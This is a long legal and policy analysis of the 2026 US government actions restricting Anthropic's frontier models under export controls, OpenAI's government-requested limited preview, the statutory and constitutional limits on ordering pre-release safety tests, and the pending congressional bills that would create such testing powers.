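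Lutnick's letter seems to rest on the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to reach "mere usage". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, under this theory, a company could export a model even if both the model and the user stayed in the United States.

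BIS's own past interpretations are the main difficulty. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and companies have widely relied on them. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology to anyone.

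Commerce could answer that a frontier model differs from ordinary software because people can copy its abilities by using it. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model one.

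The comparison is good but imperfect, because the object code exclusion applies only inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad has still exported it. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for foreigners living in the United States. For users overseas, Commerce has to argue that the developer is "sending or taking" the model out of the country, and the developer's best answer is that the model hasn't moved.

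Rozenshtein largely agrees with the Harvard essay on whether using a model remotely is an export, which he thought "far from clear". He sounds more favourable to the government than the essay does when he calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was comparing it with the Pentagon's attempt to brand Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He also wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The main difference is that he gives more weight to the possibility of controlling dangerous answers, while the essay objects that the letter named the models and never mentioned their answers.

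### A pending bill and an abandoned lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, would settle much of the argument. It would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items as well as for exports, and punish violations, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they aren't allowed to buy.

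The bill is awkward for Commerce because it implies that BIS doesn't have this power yet. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that "as the laws and regulations are written", controls on physical exports don't cover remote access (Office of Rep. Lawler's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026)). A judge might find that persuasive, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power. One chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

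In June the Remote Access Security Act was before the Senate Banking Committee, and supporters were still campaigning for it. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS restrict remote use that might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If it became law, the government would have a much better basis for a letter like the one to Anthropic, but the new power would cover only foreigners' access and would not let BIS require testing.

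Anthropic didn't challenge the June 12 order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

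Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on that question, so Commerce can use the same theory again. The next developer to receive a letter will have a good argument against it but no ruling to rely on.

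The timing helps the government, because a company losing money every day has a strong reason to make a deal before a judge can rule. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

### From a licence to a test

A licence requirement is a hold on release to foreigners. BIS can also demand records from companies to enforce the export rules. Congress gave it no express power to order a developer to run a safety test or hand over a model for testing, but BIS could try to get a test through its control over the licence.

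The simplest way to get a model tested would be through the licence application. Under section 744.22(e), BIS starts from a presumption of refusal, so the developer would have to persuade officials that foreign access was safe. BIS could say it wouldn't be persuaded without test results from CAISI. The developer could refuse the test and go without the licence, much as a company can withdraw a medical device from FDA's review. Getting a licence might also be slow, since the executive order on licence applications gives the agencies up to 90 days, and a leading developer may release several models in that time.

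BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, and breaking them is illegal. These conditions usually limit who may use an item and for what. BIS could reasonably defend a condition that CAISI test each new version's safeguards against use in hacking before foreigners get access, because weak safeguards would make the model more useful to a foreign intelligence service. A condition that the developer test whether the model gives bad medical advice would be harder to defend.

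As far as the public record shows, Commerce used neither method in June. Instead, it bargained with Anthropic, which made commitments, and Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. In its June 30 post, Anthropic said that when a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. The partners can run their own evaluations before the broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and a "significant" amount of its computing power. This arrangement is close to what an access order would require. The commitments listed in Lutnick's letter, as Reuters described it, include only cooperation on protocols for future models, so Anthropic may have volunteered the detailed promise on testing.

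Commerce probably could not enforce the promise directly. Lutnick said he might bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, but section 744.22(b) doesn't list a broken promise among the grounds for requiring a licence. He would again have to find an unacceptable risk that the model would reach a foreign intelligence service. He might argue that a powerful model posed such a risk if no government tester had examined it, and a court might accept that argument for a model with known hacking abilities.

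The letter of June 12 also came after release, too late to secure a test beforehand. Section 744.22(b) doesn't require BIS to wait that long. A licence requirement applies to exports that haven't happened yet, so BIS could send a letter as soon as a developer announced a launch date. A letter at that stage might do even more damage, because it could stop foreign researchers who handle the weights from finishing the model.

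An early letter would be hard to support with evidence. If the developer that turned CAISI away were about to launch, BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk in a model that no official had used. Kessler says BIS depends on CAISI for its assessments, and CAISI can't assess a model it hasn't seen. Officials could point to the developer's previous model, its published benchmark scores or reports from its business partners. That might be enough if the developer had a record of building strong hacking models, but with a newcomer BIS would be close to guessing.

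The developer could also release an untested model to most people living in the United States without breaking the export rules, by verifying its customers' identities, keeping foreign employees away from the model and launching for Americans only. A leading company would give up a great deal of foreign income by doing this.

A developer that publishes its model's weights might have another way to avoid export controls. The regulations don't cover published software, so nobody needs a licence to share a program that anyone can download. The developer could argue that posting the weights publicly is publication, not a controlled export. This exclusion would be less useful to Anthropic because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, the company had kept the software itself secret. The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless describes the exclusion as a "plausible out" for Anthropic.

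Instead of writing to individual companies, BIS could adopt something closer to a general testing rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify worrying technical features and publish a temporary control on all models that have them, using a category of the control list reserved for new technologies. BIS could then add an exception for models that CAISI had tested. Every developer would know the rule in advance, and most would probably choose the test over a licence application. The rule would still fail if courts decided that using a model isn't an export, and it wouldn't restrict Americans' access. BIS shows little interest in such a rule. Kessler expects the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but when a Republican member asked about the agency's approach to rulemaking and enforcement, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

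The Treasury's sanctions rules avoid one of these problems, since its measures against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and the protection for informational materials applies in full to its rules.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, which it had planned to open to everyone. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at the government's request it began with "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it shared with officials.

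OpenAI seems to have agreed without much enthusiasm. In its announcement, it said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It had agreed because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his own message about the limited launch with "Bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

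Nobody has reported a letter, a licence requirement or any other legal order to OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to the government's request and held back the broad launch for at least 12 days. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best models, while Fable was still unavailable.

### Whether the government is now licensing models

The Center for American Progress argues that these events together amount to a licensing system, though no single one creates it. In its view, the President now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and the shutdown of Fable is an implicit threat to every other developer. It worries most that officials could abuse this power because the rules are secret. They could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse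 it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. It doesn't claim that the government was wrong to worry about Mythos, and it accepts that another administration might have done the same.

There is real evidence for the reply that the companies took part by choice. Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI gave a commercial reason for its limited preview. Both companies also have interests beyond any one model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that an open fight with the administration could have interfered with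 Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. At the time of the June order, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which would be unusual for a licensing system.

The reply is more convincing about testing than about release. Developers were giving the government early access long before June 12 and would probably have continued. But Anthropic did not withdraw Fable by choice. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration had asked it to do so voluntarily and Amodei had resisted. For the next 18 days the company needed an actual licence, despite the disclaimer about licensing in Order 14409.

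Kessler's testimony also weakens the idea that later cooperation was voluntary. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models if they ignored the voluntary path. Because Kessler holds that power, a developer can reasonably treat his next request as more than a request. Whether such pressure is unlawful is a constitutional question.

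The Center for American Progress is therefore right about how releases worked in the summer of 2026, at least for the two companies involved. But "licensing" may be too generous a word, because an ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria, applies them to everyone and issues a decision that an applicant can challenge. Anthropic learned of its licence requirement late on a Friday afternoon and got few details of what it had to fix. Officials only made a request of OpenAI, so it had no decision to challenge.

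## Constitutional and administrative limits on a testing order

No court has decided whether a federal agency can order tests of an unreleased model. Suppose the Commerce Secretary relies on section 705 of the Defense Production Act to issue such an order to the developer that refused CAISI. The order requires the developer to run tests for hacking and biological weapons, give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards, and delay the launch until testing is finished. The developer sues in federal district court and asks the judge to suspend the order immediately.

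The judge would probably begin with the statute, because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can settle a case without them.

### The best reading of the statute

Until 2024, the government would have had an advantage in court because *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now find the best reading themselves.

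The developer would argue that section 705 covers reports and inspections of things that already exist, and that Congress would have used other words if it had meant to cover tests. The government's best reply relies on *Loper Bright* itself, where the Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion and cited "appropriate" as a word that does so. Section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so a judge should hesitate to second-guess the President about which information the government needs.

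But the judge would still decide where that discretion ends. Discretion to decide what the government needs to know doesn't obviously extend to deciding what counts as an inspection, and it provides no support for delaying the launch.

Courts may also give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially if it dates from the statute's early years and has stayed the same. BIS's long record of industrial surveys would help the government defend a demand for existing test results, but BIS has no such record of ordering tests. President Biden's reporting requirement, the nearest precedent, came 73 years after the Act and lasted less than 15 months.

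### Major questions

The developer would also argue that an order this important needs more than a plausible reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) considered an EPA plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. Congress had let EPA set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had always used that power to make each plant run more cleanly, but no existing coal plant could meet the new limits that way. Owners would have had to generate less, invest in cleaner plants or buy credits. EPA expected coal's share of the country's electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

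The Court rejected the plan, six to three. It held that in "extraordinary cases" an agency must show "clear congressional authorization" for the power it claims. Several facts counted against EPA:

- It had found a new power in an old statute, in a provision that it had seldom used.
- Congress had repeatedly considered similar programmes and declined to enact them.
- The plan required judgments about the electricity grid, and EPA had admitted in a budget request that this was expertise it hadn't traditionally needed.

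A testing order has some of the same weaknesses. Section 705 is an old provision for administering the rest of the Act, and no President has used it to hold back a product. BIS also lacks the relevant expertise, since its head told Congress that it looks to CAISI for model evaluations. But BIS has used section 705 regularly, and the absence of a testing law is weaker evidence than a series of rejected bills.

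The government would also argue that a testing order does not raise a major question. The Court has applied the doctrine to the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and to a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers, whereas a few weeks of testing would cost a handful of rich companies very little. This argument is good for the tests alone but less convincing for the delay, because a power to decide when the leading AI models go on sale would affect every business that uses them.

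### What the tariff ruling adds

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court again considered a new use of an old statute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs. President Trump had claimed that the Act's power to "regulate" importation during an emergency let him tax any product from any country, at any rate and for as long as he liked.

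The developer could borrow an argument that all six justices in the majority accepted. When Congress gives a President power over tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits, but the emergency statute's long list of powers doesn't include a power to tax. Congress has also been explicit when it wanted tests, as with chemicals and aircraft designs, but section 705's list of powers doesn't include testing. The comparison isn't exact, because the justices put great weight on the fact that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and nobody thinks of product testing that way.

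Of the six justices, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to, partly because Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation too. That may not help the government much, because a judge could still find that section 705 doesn't cover tests without mentioning the doctrine.

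National security is a more promising argument for the government. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply in foreign affairs. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies and, for tariffs, one for foreign affairs, but he left open the possibility of an exception for other powers that touch foreign affairs. Commerce would therefore do better to describe its order as protection against foreign intelligence services than as consumer safety.

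The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before it lost in court, according to The Regulatory Review, and importers are now seeking refunds. A developer that obeyed a testing order and later won couldn't get its secrets back in the same way, because the testers would already know what the model can do. To protect them, it would have to persuade the judge to suspend the order before the tests began.

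### Notice, reasons and paperwork

If the judge found that section 705 allowed the order, the developer would challenge how Commerce issued it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposal, take comments and answer the important ones before making a binding rule. The agency can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency.

An order to one company usually doesn't need public comment, so the developer would argue that Commerce was really making a rule for the whole industry. That argument would be persuasive if every developer got the same order, though the FTC defeated a similar one when it demanded reports from about 450 manufacturers.

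Defense Production Act regulations and export controls, both of which the government might use, are exempt from the APA's rulemaking requirements. The Defense Production Act has its own 30-day comment period, but officials can waive it in urgent and compelling circumstances. Export controls are also exempt from the APA's provisions for judicial review. Commerce's theory of what counts as an export is weak, but a developer that received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic on June 12 would have difficulty challenging it, because the developer would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or gone completely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", which rarely succeeds.

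Where the APA's review provisions apply, a court must set aside an arbitrary order. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it thought the belts wouldn't work. The Court held that the administration should have considered requiring airbags alone.

Commerce would need to explain why it chose these tests, why the developer's own results weren't good enough and why it hadn't sent the same order to competitors with similar models. It would have to give these reasons when it issued the order, which EPA failed to do in the solvent case. The government could reply that some of its evidence is classified, and a judge can examine such evidence in private. A court that finds the reasons inadequate usually sends the order back to the agency, and a developer 30 days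 from launch could release its model before Commerce tries again.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a smaller obstacle. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions must first get approval from OMB, the President's budget office, after two rounds of public notice lasting 60 and 30 days. Without that approval, nobody can be punished for ignoring the questions. An investigation of a particular company is exempt.

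The Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies when an agency seeks information from ten or more respondents. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but Commerce couldn't safely rely on that, because OMB's regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry go to at least ten. The regulations also exclude product samples and facts that officials observe directly, so the Act might apply to a developer's report of its own tests but not to tests by CAISI. Even where the Act applies, OMB can quickly approve an urgent request for up to 180 days. OMB would be unlikely to block an order that the President wanted, since it answers to him.

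### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the requirement, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

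The right to object before being penalized is a modest protection. The Court approved of administrative subpoenas that give recipients this right, even though officials can issue them without evidence that anyone has broken the law. It cited a government count of about 335 separate federal powers to issue such subpoenas. So a developer couldn't refuse a demand for test results just because Commerce had no grounds for suspicion, but it could insist on going to court before anyone prosecuted it under section 705.

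CAISI's use of the model would be more intrusive. The developer would call it a search of private property, and also a seizure if CAISI copied the weights. Commerce could respond by getting an administrative warrant from a judge, who would review whether the inspection follows reasonable and neutral standards.

The government might instead claim that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, in which inspectors don't always need a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported that the Court declined to add hotels, partly because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A frontier model may well pose such a risk, but AI developers have no comparable history of government inspection.

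Even in a closely regulated industry, the law has to make inspections regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant. *Patel* faulted the Los Angeles ordinance for giving police too much discretion over which hotels to search. An order that rested on a secret threshold, like the one under Order 14409, would be open to the same criticism.

### Trade secrets and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to get its pesticides registered, and it objected when Congress let the EPA disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products.

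Whether EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the government had promised when the company handed over the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | A taking if EPA broke the promise and Monsanto wasn't fully compensated |
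| From October 1, 1978 | Disclosure and use on stated terms | No taking |

A developer that gave its model to the government under section 705 would fall between the second and third rows, because the developer would know from the start that the section's promise of confidentiality has an exception for the national defence.

The government would cite *Monsanto* to argue that companies can't object to giving up data in return for permission to sell a dangerous product. The developer would answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers had to give the government 47% of one year's crop to be allowed to sell the rest. The Court held that this was a taking. According to FindLaw's summary, selling produce across state lines is not a "benefit" that the government can trade for constitutional rights. The Court distinguished raisins from hazardous chemicals in a passage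 quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*.

A model that can break into computer networks is more like the pesticides in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto than the raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. But Monsanto needed a federal registration to sell its pesticides, while an AI developer needs no federal permission to release a model. Until Congress requires such permission, the government can't offer it in exchange for a developer's submission to testing.

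A testing order may not take much of the developer's property. If CAISI tested the model on the developer's own computers and kept the results secret, the developer would still have sole control of the weights. A leak would be far more serious, because a trade secret is worth little once competitors have it. Even then, a court wouldn't normally stop an authorised programme on this ground. Under *Monsanto*, the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, so the takings clause could make a testing order expensive for the government without making it unlawful.

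### Whether a delayed release is censorship

The First Amendment is the most serious constitutional obstacle to delaying a launch. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. The developer would argue that officials can't make it submit a model for approval any more than they could demand to read a newspaper before it is printed. The government would compare the model to a drug or an aircraft, which has to pass tests because of what it does.

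The constitutional limits on a testing order depend largely on whether a model, or what it writes, is speech. Courts considered part of this question in disputes over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should take account of what the code does when it runs. The argument for protecting a model's weights is weaker, since nobody can read them. A developer that publishes its weights for other researchers could still argue that it is sharing knowledge.

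Rulings on whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers have been mixed. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, the Free Speech Center reported.

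A Georgia state court had suggested that AI output could be expressive speech, as Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* notes. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also considers AI output speech, and thinks letting the government decide what a model may say would be clearly worse.

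More cases are pending. In July 2026 Google failed to have a defamation suit over its AI's false statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law applies to statements, so such suits make it a little harder to argue that AI output isn't speech, though they also show that protection has limits. The same month, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against software that digitally undresses people. Mike Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, considers the law badly drafted and almost certainly unconstitutional. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the plaintiff disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

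A court could uphold a testing order even if the First Amendment applied to it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose its American users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but it used a fairly lenient test because Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting data, not about the opinions on the app. Commerce would seek the same test by arguing that it is concerned with whether a model can take over a power station's computers, not with the political content of its output.

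The argument that a testing order regulates conduct rather than speech is stronger for hacking, where the danger is what the model does, than for biological weapons, where the danger is often the information in an answer. The argument would fail if officials delayed a model's release because of political bias, since the government would then be judging opinions.

The length of the delay also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films and held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case. If judges applied those rules to AI, Commerce might be able to defend a fixed 30-day pause, but an order to wait until officials are satisfied would probably fail.

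### Being made to report

Requiring the developer to report its test results raises a separate First Amendment problem, because the government generally can't force people to speak. It has more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts about their products, and companies routinely give regulators such facts. The Supreme Court approved a requirement of this kind for advertising in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), but courts disagree about how far that decision applies outside advertising.

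In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked two California reporting requirements. The requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and the one in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies tell the state how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. In both cases the court thought the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

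Commerce could reduce this risk by asking developers for facts, such as how many of 50 hacking tasks a model completed. A developer would have a better reason to refuse if asked for its opinion on whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Requests and conditions

Officials could avoid many of these disputes by asking for testing instead of ordering it. The Administrative Procedure Act mostly limits court challenges to final agency action, and an informal request, such as a phone call from the White House, usually doesn't qualify.

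The main constitutional limit on such pressure comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

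A developer could cite Kessler's remark that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for companies that ignore the voluntary path. The government would reply that he was describing powers he lawfully holds. That reply is incomplete because Vullo also had real power over insurers, and the violations she allegedly offered to overlook were real. But the developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. A request to test a model, without delaying its release or objecting to its outputs, may not involve speech.

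A developer would also need evidence of a threat. OpenAI would have a difficult case over GPT-5.6, because it said publicly that it had accepted the limited launch as the best path to a broad one. Damages are unlikely. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim, because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. A developer could still ask a judge to forbid further threats.

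The government can also attach conditions to contracts and licences. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS. Congress required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that Congress could decide what the money paid for, but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the programme.

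Under that rule, an agency can test the model it is buying. A condition that let CAISI delay all the company's other models would go beyond the purchase, and the developer could challenge it if releasing a model is speech. The government would reply that a hacking test doesn't require anyone to profess a belief, which is a strong defense of the test but doesn't address the delay.

### What a clear statute would change

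If Congress expressly gave an agency power to order tests and delay releases, the arguments about the best reading of the statute and the major questions doctrine would largely disappear. Congress would have to give the agency some guidance on how to use the power, but that requirement is easy to meet. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme that lets the FCC set the size of a multibillion-dollar charge on phone companies under fairly general instructions.

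Congress could also remove most of the procedural obstacles. It could exempt testing orders from the Paperwork Reduction Act, let the agency act without public comment and, as it did for chemicals, choose how closely courts review the agency's reasons. The agency would still have to follow whatever procedure Congress chose, and EPA's loss shows that it would have to justify its orders adequately even with an express power to require tests.

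The constitutional limits would remain, but good drafting could make them easier to satisfy. Letting developers go to court before facing penalties would meet the rule in *Patel*. Clear terms for how officials may use and share a model would put developers in the position of Monsanto after 1978, when the company knew what it was giving up. If officials leaked the weights in violation of those terms, the government might owe a very large sum.

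Delaying a model's release for testing raises a First Amendment problem that Congress can't remove by statute. Congress could reduce the legal risk by limiting the tests to dangerous abilities, setting a short deadline, and requiring the government to go to court for any extension. An order to test and report, with no power to stop the release, would carry even less legal risk, but the developer could then release the model before anyone had read the results.

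Even with a statute, officials could ask for more than it allowed. *Vullo* would still apply to threats meant to punish or suppress speech. A developer could also cite the statute to show that a request exceeded the agency's powers, but the developer would still have to be willing to refuse.

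## The bills that would create a testing power

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give an agency at least part of the power to test frontier models. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee that day and had gone no further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, and it was still before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act*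 (2026). All three bills have sponsors from both parties.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Energy Department | Commerce Department | Homeland Security Department, through CISA |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, but only the largest developers need regular assessments | Built with computing worth over $100 million, by companies earning at least $500 million a year from such technology |
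| Trigger | Any release outside the developer's custody | The developer's size for assessments, an imminent catastrophic risk for a hold | A serious incident outside testing |
| Time limit | None for finishing the tests | 45 days for a first hold, then 90 days at a time | None for a shutdown order |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day over assessments, $10 million over a hold | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
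| Court review | No special procedure | Federal district court in Washington, mostly after a final order | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days |

A fourth bill, drafted by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, may matter more than any of these. In September, Semafor described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text wasn't public then. Cruz said it would address catastrophic "biological or nuclear threats", which leaves open whether it would cover hacking, the danger that prompted most of the government's actions in 2026.

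### A duty to hand over the model

The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to an access order. It would require developers to participate in a new Energy Department testing programme and supply whatever materials the programme needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer couldn't release the model outside the company until it complied. The department would attack the model with techniques at least as strong as those it expected real attackers to use, run some tests in classified settings, and give the developer a formal report.

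This would cover the developer that refused CAISI, as long as its model was above the computing threshold. If the developer released the model anyway and kept refusing for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million.

The bill is much less clear about what happens after the developer hands over the model. It sets no passing score, so a developer could release a model that did very badly on the tests. It also doesn't define when a developer has "participated". If supplying the materials is enough, the developer could release the model the next day, before any testing. If participation lasts until the department finishes testing, a slow department could keep the model off the market indefinitely.

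The bill also has no confidentiality clause for the weights, which is strange because it would let the government collect the most valuable secrets of every leading AI company. It doesn't require the developer to prepare a version with reduced safeguards either, although testers with the weights could try to remove the safeguards themselves.

Some of these gaps make more sense if the programme is an experiment. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly with licensing, and the programme would end after seven years. The idea also appears in at least one other proposal, a much larger draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which contains sections on an obligation to participate and an evaluation programme.

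### Licensed evaluators and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the testing to private organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. A "very large" developer, with revenue of more than $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation.

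The evaluator would get access to the developer's records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks well enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh them.

Section 5(h) comes close to creating a power to order tests. The Under Secretary could require an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. A new model that was much better at hacking would presumably count as such a change. But the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework and practices. The Under Secretary could issue rules setting minimum requirements for assessments, but section 5(h) doesn't mention ordering a particular test of a particular model.

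FRONTIER also doesn't require an assessment before each release. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's risks "before, or concurrently with" releasing it, so it could publish both at the same time. The first compulsory assessments might also be a long way off, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after it licensed the first available evaluator.

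A newcomer with one very capable model might be too small to need an evaluator. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them, so as training became cheaper, a growing number of dangerous models could fall outside the law.

Commerce's power to stop a release would cover every frontier developer, whatever its size. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order of up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first.
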